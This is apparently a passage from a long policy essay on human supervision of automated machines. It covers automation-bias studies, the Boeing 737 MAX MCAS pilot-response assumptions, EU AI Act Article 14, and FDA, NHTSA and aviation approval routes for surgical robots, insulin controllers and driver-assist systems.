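The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias had tested experts on work like their own. Three of the nine had also done so, and they found a much weaker bias. This is a fair objection to the older literature, but it applies less to the mammogram and breathing-failure experiments, whose participants were doctors working on familiar problems. Even those doctors, however, knew that no patient would suffer from a wrong answer.

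*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, reports smaller numbers. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, the AI led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above or below 25%. In 29 it led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher than 7%.

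A supervisor may miss a machine's error by deferring to the machine, or because they would have made a mistake on their own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that separates these two reasons, because doctors diagnosed the same cases with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the doctor's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the doctor had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the doctor gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one. By comparison, assistance turned 477 wrong diagnoses into correct ones.

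The doctor and the AI together did better than the doctor alone, but the doctor still caught at most 27 of the AI's 120 errors, or 23%. Deference explains a small part of the shortfall, which arose mostly because the doctor and the AI found the same cases hard. The formula for the harm rate therefore has to use the probability of catching the errors the machine actually makes, which a supervisor's general competence may not predict well. If a machine fails mainly where people also fail, even a fully alert supervisor will miss most of its errors.

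Doctors reading images have time to think, and the machine does nothing until they decide. Someone supervising a moving machine faces the same problem of judgement but has limited time to decide.

### An assumption about pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots are the best trained supervisors of automated machines, and regulators let aircraft manufacturers rely on them to respond when automation fails. Boeing did so with a system in the 737 MAX that most pilots had never encountered in that form.

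The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that this angle had passed a threshold. MCAS followed simple programmed rules and used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

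Boeing had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS acted when it should not, and chose "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, would need no exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, allowed these assumptions. The report gives no number of seconds for "immediately".

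According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX, FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to presume that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and deal with it within four seconds. Boeing treated a fault in MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, as the same event. An international panel of aviation authorities later looked for studies supporting the FAA's figures on pilot recognition and reaction times and found none.

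Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator in 2012. One of its pilots, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". A Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether they should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA.

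The test was also easier than the real event. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated MCAS's movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that would trigger it. In flight, a false angle reading also makes the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the air seemed to have several faults with different checklists, while those in the simulator had only one.

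In two airliner crashes, the longer the pilots took to understand an automatic system's error, the less able they were to correct it. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The recorder showed that the system, MCAS, had moved the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered nearly all of these movements before they lost control. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after only two activations without a response from the pilots, the control column became too heavy to move. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew identified the two switches that cut off the stabiliser motor and apparently used them, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. Shortly before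 the crash the switches seem to have been back on, and MCAS moved the nose down once more.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same false reading. They noticed the automatic movements and used the cut-off switches to stop the motor. When they turned it back on, the problem returned, so they cut it off again and landed safely. Three trained crews faced the same fault, and one of them caught it. All three could feel the nose going down, but they differed in how soon they found out why.

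The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond quickly and correctly. It also recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for checking such assumptions. MCAS followed written rules rather than learned ones, so anyone with access to it could have read them line by line. Yet when a Boeing engineer asked in 2016 what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down. Reading the software could not have revealed the other mistaken assumption, that pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

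### What the law asks of supervision

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These systems include many medical devices that use AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state".

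The article covers most of what a supervisor needs, but not time. It does not require a provider to show that a person can notice an error and press the stop button before the harm occurs, though one could argue that oversight is not "effective" otherwise. The safe state is also harder to find for some machines than for others. A bone mill usually does no further damage once it stops, but a person with type 1 diabetes who stops their insulin pump and does nothing else receives no insulin, which is dangerous within hours.

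The clause on automation bias has attracted the most criticism. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on what providers must do and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that a duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. The Volvo study supports the doubt about awareness, since its drivers had heard about the limits of Pilot Assist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also supports it, tracing the bias partly to people's preference for mental shortcuts, which a reminder does not remove.

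None of this binds device manufacturers yet. According to the law firm CMS, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The rules may change again before then. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, reports that the European Commission has proposed making the ordinary medical device rules the main framework for AI devices.

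The United States has no equivalent article for devices. The nearest thing is the list of risks in Agler's talk, which has no legal force but shows what the FDA is worried about. One risk is that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt or override it, which is the time condition in other words. Another is automation bias, which Agler calls well documented across healthcare AI. A third is loss of situational awareness, because a user who interacts less with the device knows less about the state of the device and the patient. Agler also lists a system's failure to adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected change in the patient, which is when the supervisor has to take over.

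Nearly all the possible remedies in the talk are tests of the machine, such as bench tests, animal studies and validation of the algorithm. Only human factors testing, in which people like the intended users try the device in realistic conditions, is aimed directly at the supervisor. Clinical studies can also measure how the machine and supervisor perform together, if ordinary staff rather than the inventors treat the patients.

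In the same talk, Agler hopes that automatic ventilators will let each caregiver look after more patients in a pandemic, and that automation will reduce the mental load on users. These are real advantages, but they also mean that each machine gets less attention. A manufacturer who claims them should not also assume that users will catch errors as often as a nurse with one patient would.

### Whether design can restore supervision

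Many critics think that human oversight is a formality that reassures the public and provides someone to blame. Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, said that too many people see it as a "panacea" and stop worrying about an AI once a person looks over it. The evidence from drivers and doctors gives this criticism a good deal of support, but the criticism applies to supervision that nobody designed. Several of the same studies show that details of design change what supervisors do.

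Attention monitoring has the most evidence behind it. Tesla's reminders did change behaviour. Drivers responded within about three seconds on average, and the alarms escalated only 72 times in all of their driving. But the system accepted a nudge of the wheel as a sign of attention, so drivers nudged the wheel. A camera that follows the eyes measures attention more directly. Drivers may also tolerate it better than one would expect. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) found that nearly nine in ten owners of cars with Subaru's camera system kept it on most or all of the time. These self-reports show that people accept the system, but not that it prevents crashes.

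Giving the driver something to do also seems to help. Some cars switch off the automatic steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel, and others let the driver steer along with it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers used to shared steering were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in a tricky situation than drivers used to the first design. Bainbridge's argument would predict this, since people who keep doing part of a task stay in practice.

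Forced confirmations make the machine wait for a person. Tidepool Loop asks the user to confirm a correction dose. When a system identifies someone by their face or other bodily features, Article 14 requires two competent people to check the result separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border control. A confirmation gives the person time to check, because the action cannot come first, but it does not help them understand what they are checking. Some Tesla drivers learned to satisfy a reminder without looking up. Users may likewise start approving confirmations without checking when the requests appear several times a day and the proposed action is nearly always right, although this is an inference from a different task.

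Designers can also hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues gave half the clinicians in their study a version of the AI that withheld its doubtful predictions and told users that it was deferring to them. Accuracy partly recovered, but these clinicians left more patients without a treatment they needed, especially if they had not previously used AI in their practice. They appear to have treated a withheld prediction as meaningful, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it was not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing doctors the reasons for an AI's output does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong answers.

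Slowing the machine down changes the other side of the inequality. At 60 km/h, with the same 2.5 seconds and the same braking, the driver in the earlier example needs about 62 metres to stop instead of 125. Both cars that Li and colleagues tested stayed in their lane at 60 km/h on a curve where they left it at 120. Robodoc's speed limiter works on the same principle. But a slower operation keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer, and few drivers would buy a system limited to 60 km/h on a motorway.

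No such adjustment is enough for some errors. A lane warning that comes half a second before the car crosses the line gives the driver too little time to react, and a surgeon cannot see that a cut is off by a millimetre if it looks perfect. Protection against these errors has to come from the machine itself, as when Robodoc's force limit stops the cutter without waiting for the surgeon, or from evidence required before the machine goes on sale.

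## Permission before use: medical devices, cars and aircraft

How much evidence a company must produce before it sells a supervised machine depends on the industry and the country, and in American medicine also on the legal route. Johnson & Johnson tested a machine that sedates patients on about 1,000 people before the FDA allowed its sale. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robots, got permission for a new cancer operation after a trial with 53 people. The requirements differed partly because the sedation machine did more by itself, and partly because of the legal route. Johnson & Johnson had to prove that its machine was safe and effective in its own right, while Intuitive only had to show that its robot was equivalent to an older device.

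### Classes and routes in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as Agler explained in the August 2026 talk on autonomous devices. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, mostly have to follow general rules on registration, manufacturing quality and honest labelling. Class II is for moderate-risk devices and adds "special controls", requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test or warning. Class III is for high-risk devices, such as artificial heart valves. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, an industry guide, puts every FDA-regulated surgical robot in Class II.

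Most Class II devices that need permission get it through clearance, also called 510(k) after a section of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker chooses an earlier device, called the predicate, to compare with the new one. The two must have the same intended use, which the FDA checks first. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

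The comparison with an earlier device dates from 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA broad power to review devices before sale and thousands were already on the market. The FDA's clearance letters still refer to devices sold before 28 May of that year. A cleared device can itself become a predicate, so a robot cleared in 2026 may depend on decades of comparisons that lead back to a device nobody reviewed. Companies may not present a clearance as official FDA approval, because the agency has only judged the device to be equivalent to another one.

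A device that fails the comparison, or has no comparable device, goes into Class III by default. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification. The FDA then judges the device on its own merits, writes special controls for its type and creates a new class, which later devices can enter through a 510(k).

Premarket approval is the strictest route. The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and the FDA often asks a panel of outside experts for advice. An approved Class III device cannot serve as a predicate, so a competitor has to submit its own evidence.

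| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | Can later devices use it as a predicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Class II with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | Yes |
| De Novo | New type of low or moderate risk | Special controls are enough to manage the risks, and the benefits outweigh them | Yes, this is the start of a new chain |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness of this device | No |

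Devices that treat fewer than 8,000 patients a year in the United States can qualify for an exemption, under which the maker need only show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk. Most of the surgical robots that Lee and colleagues counted had come through 510(k). The route a device takes to market also affects whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer.

### Bone mills and their ancestors

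Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) describes a 1992 hip replacement at a Sacramento hospital, which used Robodoc, as the first appearance of a surgical robot in the United States. The FDA did not clear Robodoc for hips until 2008, after clinical trials. It cleared Robodoc's successor, the TSolution One, for hips in 2015 and for knees in 2019. In 2026 Curexo named the TSolution One as the predicate for CUVIS-joint.

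The FDA has no class written specifically for machines that cut bone by themselves. It regulates orthopaedic robots as stereotaxic instruments, which its regulation describes as a rigid frame with a calibrated guide for positioning a probe in the brain or another part of the nervous system. It puts the da Vinci robots in the class "Endoscope and Accessories". Both choices make some sense. A bone mill, like the frame, holds a tool at a planned position relative to the patient. But the mill does its own cutting, while a surgeon using a frame pushes the probe in by hand.

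A device that raises a "different question" of safety from the device it is compared with cannot be cleared by 510(k), however good its data are. The FDA decided that a self-moving cutter does not raise one, so the maker can answer safety concerns with tests of accuracy and of the stop button. That view is defensible because a surgeon with a handheld saw can also cut in the wrong place or damage a ligament. But a self-moving cutter changes how the mistake happens and who is in a position to notice it. The usual safety question, whether the bone is cut correctly, does not cover whether a surgeon who is only watching will stop the arm in time.

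The knee version of the TSolution One was supported by a clinical trial, while Curexo, later in the chain, relied mainly on laboratory and cadaver tests. This is how 510(k) is supposed to work, because repeating a trial for every similar machine would cost money and expose more patients to experiments. It is reasonable as long as the later machine is similar in the respects that matter. One of these is registration, which depends as much on the surgeon's hands and the maker's software as on the arm.

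Comparison with the predicate also determines how good the new machine has to be. Liow and colleagues had to abandon the robot in 10% of their early TSolution One knee operations. A successor with the same rate would be no worse than its predicate, and 510(k) does not require it to be better. Pressure to improve may still come from the market, if surgeons demand it.

### Starting a new chain

The Anovo, a robot for gynaecological operations through the vagina, was authorised by De Novo and later served as a predicate. According to a file hosted by Innolitics, the FDA authorised it in February 2021 with a grasper as its instrument. The surgeon moves its arms from a console. When the maker wanted to add scissors and a hook electrode, it filed a 510(k) comparing them with its own robot, and left the rest of the system unchanged. In July 2026 the FDA also used De Novo to authorise Ottava, Johnson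 & Johnson's robot for abdominal surgery. Rival makers can now cite Ottava as a predicate if they can show the same intended use and sufficiently similar technology. The first company therefore pays for the evidence and, in effect, helps set the test that later companies must meet.

The agency often creates classes of this kind. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of announcements by its device centre, has eight notices of new classifications under 9 September 2026. One is for a "cooperative powered surgical assist device" for ear, nose and throat surgery.

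Insulin controllers are the best example of how the route to market relates to autonomy. In 2016 Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system on the US market to adjust the background dose automatically in both directions, had to go through premarket approval. Three years later the FDA used De Novo to put Control-IQ in Class II, although Control-IQ also gives correction doses by itself. Tidepool Loop then went through clearance. The FDA allowed more autonomy by a lighter route, presumably because it had by then seen how such controllers fail and could specify what a new one must demonstrate. A device type can therefore move down in class as evidence accumulates, but new devices must still meet special controls written for automatic dosing. The bone mills never got a class of their own with requirements for hands-off cutting.

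### Predicate creep

Predicate creep is the gradual drift of a chain of cleared devices away from the first one. Each device is close to the one before it, but small differences can accumulate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each comparison can rule out only differences of more than two percentage points in the complication rate. After five links, the last device could be ten points worse than the first, even though each of the five decisions was correct on its own terms. Metal-on-metal hip implants are the usual cautionary example. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR hip system without a clinical trial, by comparison with earlier hips, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced.

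A recent dispute concerns the da Vinci SP, a version of the robot that works through a single incision. On 15 December 2025 the FDA cleared it for nipple-sparing mastectomy, which removes the breast tissue but keeps the nipple and most of the skin. In the summary attached to the FDA letter, Intuitive described the application as a change of labelling only, with no technical change to the robot. The predicate, the device used for comparison, was the same robot as cleared for removing tissue through the anus. Before that clearance, Intuitive had obtained others for urology, throat surgery through the mouth, chest surgery, and surgery on the colon and rectum.

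Intuitive kept the same machine but widened its operating conditions one at a time, and each wider set became the starting point for the next. The FDA accepted that the intended use had not changed, since the robot was still helping a surgeon control instruments inside the body, a description broad enough to cover almost any operation.

The agency did have clinical data for the last step. Surgeons had randomly assigned 26 women to the robot and 27 to ordinary open surgery. One woman in the robot group and six in the open group had a serious complication. No robotic operation had to be converted to an open one. One open operation left tumour at the cut edge, and no robotic operation did. Removing each breast took 128 minutes on average with the robot and 85 without.

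In their *Citizen Petition* for the patient group HARMS, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026) asked the FDA on 18 February 2026 to remove mastectomy from the robot's label and to review the clearance internally. Their main argument is that the evidence covered only short-term results. Recurrence and survival matter most to a woman with breast cancer, and complications in the first weeks predict neither reliably. The petitioners object to what the FDA accepted as proof for one clearance in the chain of predicates. In this case, that is a stronger objection than one based on the chain itself, which they do not make.

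The FDA had once made the same point. FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) reminded patients and doctors that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy. The agency had issued a similar warning in 2019, prompted by a randomised trial of surgery for early cervical cancer published in 2018. Women in the trial who had keyhole operations, mostly without a robot, relapsed and died more often than women who had open surgery. Nobody had expected this from the short-term results. According to the petitioners, the agency removed both warnings from its website in 2024 without explanation.

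The warnings also drew opposition. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* called the agency's demands for long-term cancer follow-up onerous and said it was unsurprising that robot makers had not applied for cancer uses. Survival data does take years to collect, and a company can avoid the requirement by applying only for a general kind of surgery, after which surgeons use the robot on cancer patients anyway.

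The petitioners also predicted that clearing the device during a trial would weaken the incentive to finish it. The American Society of Breast Surgeons' *Robotic Reboot* (2026) reports that the trial did close before it reached its planned size because the FDA had cleared the device. *A Prospective, Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of the da Vinci SP* (Kopkash, Piltin and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for 74 women. Three of the 37 women in the robot group and eight of the 37 in the open-surgery group had serious complications. The two groups had the same number of operations in which cancer cells were too near the edge of the removed tissue, and no patient's cancer had returned.

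These results are good, and the doctors will follow the women for five years as planned, but the group is small. When an event does not occur in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence, which is 8% for 37 patients. The follow-up will also involve too few events. If 5% of women relapse within five years, each group will have about two relapses. If the robot doubled the risk, its group would have about four, and a gap of that size often arises by chance. The trial was the best opportunity to find out whether robotic mastectomy controls cancer as well as open surgery, but it is probably too small to show this.

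The petition's legal argument is weaker than its medical one. The petitioners argue that the FDA can rescind a clearance if misconduct tainted the decision. As evidence of misconduct, they cite the fact that a former head of the FDA office overseeing device reviews now works for Intuitive, but they don't show that this influenced anything. The agency could also act on the label or issue a new warning without finding misconduct. congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026), a copy of the docket from May 2026, still listed the petition as open. Meanwhile, use has spread slowly. The Robotic NSM Adoption Observatory's *Robotic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy Adoption Tracker* (2026) had found 13 hospitals and practices by 1 October, six of them with a confirmed operation.

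A surgeon decides every movement of the da Vinci, so none of this concerns autonomy, but makers of supervised machines can take the same legal step. Curexo, for example, can ask to extend CUVIS-joint to other implants or to patients with more deformed knees, each time citing its own robot as the predicate.

### SEDASYS, a machine that took the hard route

Propofol is a sedative that works within a minute and wears off quickly, but a little too much can stop a patient's breathing. In the United States, anaesthetists and specialist nurses usually give it, which adds considerably to the price of a colonoscopy. SEDASYS, made by Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon division, was meant to let the team doing the colonoscopy give light sedation without an anaesthetist at the bedside. It measured the patient's oxygen, breathing, blood pressure and heart rhythm, and tested alertness by asking the patient through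 an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If the readings or a failure to squeeze suggested too much sedation, it cut the dose or stopped the drug.

There was no predicate for a computer that controls propofol, and the risk was too high for De Novo, so the company applied for premarket approval in 2008. In its main trial, about 1,000 patients received either SEDASYS or the usual sedation from the doctor and nurse, and drops in oxygen were less severe in the SEDASYS group. An FDA panel of outside experts voted 8 to 2 in favour in 2009, but the agency refused approval in 2010. It worried that staff without anaesthesia training would be giving a drug whose label reserves it for people trained in general anaesthesia. Johnson & Johnson appealed.

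The FDA approved the machine in May 2013 with conditions. It could sedate only healthy adults, and only for colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. Users had to be trained, an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available on site, and the company had to run further studies after launch. The agency had decided that the supervisor at the bedside might not be able to rescue a patient who stopped breathing, so it required someone better qualified nearby. A 510(k) comparison has no natural place for that decision, because it assumes that the new device will have the same kind of supervisor as the predicate.

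Johnson & Johnson stopped selling SEDASYS in 2016, less than three years after approval, when sales were poor and the company was cutting costs in its device business. It did not give safety as a reason. Anaesthetists had opposed the machine from the start, and the on-site requirement reduced the saving, though it is hard to tell how much either mattered. A company considering a supervised machine today can see that the strict route took five years and ended in a product few hospitals bought, which gives it a strong reason to look for a predicate first.

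### The rules for surgical robots in 2026

On 24 September 2026 the FDA published a draft guidance on what makers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. Medmarc, which insures device makers, believes it is the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre, 34 years after the operation in Sacramento. The 50-page draft covers system stability, the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of instrument position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Guidance does not bind companies, but they seldom ignore it, because it shows what the reviewers will ask for.

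The draft's scope is narrower than its title. According to Medmarc, it covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner and excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, although some of its advice may be relevant to them. A manufacturer could reasonably read this scope as either including or excluding the bone mill. A surgeon supervises the mill, which would include it. But the draft describes the devices it covers as teleoperated, and the mill follows its own path instead. If "autonomous" has the IEC's meaning, the mill is also autonomous while it cuts, which would exclude it.

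The groups that commented had other priorities. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the agency to limit its cybersecurity demands, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. Whether simulation can replace some animal tests matters a good deal for autonomous functions, because developers can test a machine on thousands of anatomies in a simulator but not in a laboratory.

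The agency held a separate workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December. Medmarc says the topics included terminology, technical considerations and future policy for machines not yet on sale. The agency is still discussing what to call these devices, so it is some way from writing requirements for them. The same article reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, has already announced up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

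In the meantime the ordinary classes apply, and autonomy can change a device's class. Agler warned developers in the August talk that a Class II device may need premarket approval once they add an autonomous function, and advised them to ask the agency early. According to MedDeviceGuide, robots that make medical decisions under supervision will probably need premarket approval too. There is no published threshold, but autonomy alone evidently does not decide the class, since the bone mills and the insulin controllers both act by themselves and are in Class II.

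The closest thing to a principle is in a discussion paper from August 2026 about devices built on generative AI, which the FDA says is not guidance. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper places a device's functions on two axes. One runs from giving information to acting entirely without a person, and the other from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. A function that acts under continuous supervision is placed lower on the first axis than one that acts alone. A bone mill would therefore be placed lower because a surgeon supervises it, which is justified only if the surgeon can catch the errors in question. SAGES (2025), a society of American keyhole surgeons, sees a more basic problem, which is that the present classes were designed for devices with fixed functions.

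### European devices

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest. Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it manages the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. An insulin controller that reads glucose and sets the dose is therefore in class III in Europe, while the FDA puts such controllers in Class II. A bone mill has no diagnostic function and would normally be in class IIb. Private certifiers called notified bodies review the maker's evidence for class IIb and class III devices before sale, but they examine class III devices more closely. Devices certified under the older European rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if their makers applied for new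 certificates in time.

The AI Act would add a second set of requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would cover a network that recognises ligaments but not Robodoc's force limits. The postponement to August 2028 applies to all the requirements, including the oversight rules of Article 14.

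### Cars

Car makers need no permission to sell a vehicle in the United States. They certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Tesla therefore did not have to show that drivers can supervise its "FSD (Supervised)" before selling it. If the agency later finds a safety defect, it can press for a recall and order one if necessary.

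Tesla's Cybercab is a hard case for this system. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so nobody on board can drive it or act as its supervisor. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA will examine the process and data Tesla relied on, and in particular how far the certification depended on Tesla's own judgement that some standards do not apply to such a car. A manufacturer that thinks its design cannot meet a standard may ask NHTSA for an exemption, which is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, but one that decides the standard does not apply needs no permission and can expand its fleet during an audit.

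In European countries, a national authority must approve a model's type before it goes on sale, and a technical service tests it. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets the conditions for systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The maker has to show that the system monitors whether the driver is engaged and gives escalating warnings if not. The assessment includes tests on a track and on public roads and a review of the maker's safety analysis. The maker must also report on safety once the cars are in use. American drivers had been using early versions of Tesla's supervised system since 2020, but its assessment by the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, ran into 2026.

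Self-certification let researchers and regulators learn from millions of miles of real driving, but it also let drivers learn to cheat the steering-wheel sensor before anyone required a better one. Type approval delays systems that might save lives, but it makes the maker address driver attention before the system is on the road, when a wrong answer leads only to a delay. This is a strong argument for type approval of supervised machines, because good evidence on attention tends not to emerge when left to the market.

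### Aircraft

Aviation regulators also approve the design first, and they set numerical limits on the probability of failure. In the American and European guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe, normally meaning the loss of the aircraft and many deaths, must be "extremely improbable", which means no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" failures and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

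The billion comes from a rough calculation. Accident records once showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. A new design should do no worse, which gives

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together

The regulators then assumed, as a convenient guess, that an aircraft can fail catastrophically in about 100 ways. They divided the allowance equally among these, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each.

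Nobody can test for a failure rate that low, because by the same 3/n reasoning as in the mastectomy trial, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). This calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently, so much of the analysis goes into looking for anything that could disable both, such as a shared power supply or a patch of ice.

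This method does not work for software, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes and fail together. Aviation therefore regulates how people write the software. Under the standard DO-178C, the worse the consequences of a failure, the more the developer has to demonstrate. At the strictest level, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. They test each requirement, and they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. MCAS, for example, was designed to act when the angle to the airflow was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Three such conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each one can change the outcome by itself.

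A medical device maker also documents and tests its software, and the FDA reviews it, but 510(k) involves no numerical failure target of this kind. Regulators could set one for a bone mill, such as a limit on cuts outside the permitted volume per thousand operations, and a company could meet it with the same combination of analysis and redundancy. This approach would be hard to apply to failures that begin outside the machine, such as a badly recorded registration point, because they don't come from a component with a known failure rate.

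Aviation has the same problem, because all its requirements depend on how severe the applicant rates a failure, and that rating can rest on assumptions about the crew. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as "major", which allowed a probability of failure 10,000 times higher than a "catastrophic" rating would have, and the rule against single failures did not prevent the system from relying on one sensor.

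## Staged autonomy and the evidence needed for each step

Regulators usually decide only once whether a machine may be sold. After the FDA clears a bone mill, any hospital may buy one, and the conditions of use are the same for the thousandth patient as for the first. Staged autonomy splits that decision into steps. The system starts with a narrow task or under close supervision, and gets more freedom only when evidence from one step justifies the next.

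A stage is defined by what the system may do by itself, under which operating conditions, how closely a person watches it, and what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or ending the current one. Companies often leave out the evidence requirement. For example, a carmaker that sells a feature in one city and then in ten more has a staged release only if some result in the first city would have stopped the expansion.

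Regulators set some of the stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), for example, issues one permit for testing self-driving cars with a person at the wheel, another for testing without one, and a third for commercial service. Within a permit, the maker mostly decides how fast to expand. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes how Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began spreading south from San Francisco in August 2024, then added San José and began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Later that month the DMV enlarged the permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo had not yet said when its cars would reach the new areas.

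Hospitals introduce surgeons to robots in stages. Typically, a surgeon practises on a simulator, operates on the first several patients with an experienced colleague in the room, and then operates without one. This process tests the surgeon's ability to supervise the robot and assumes the robot itself works properly. A hospital can observe how a particular surgeon works with a particular robot more closely than the FDA or the maker can, but it does too few operations to notice a rare fault in the robot.

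### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A clear recent example of a staged scheme comes from software. On 5 October 2026 the New York company Nolla Health began using AI in Utah to write first-time prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their face and answer questions about their health, and the software scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber, but it waived that rule for one year, with up to two renewals, under a programme that lets companies try out products the rules would otherwise block.

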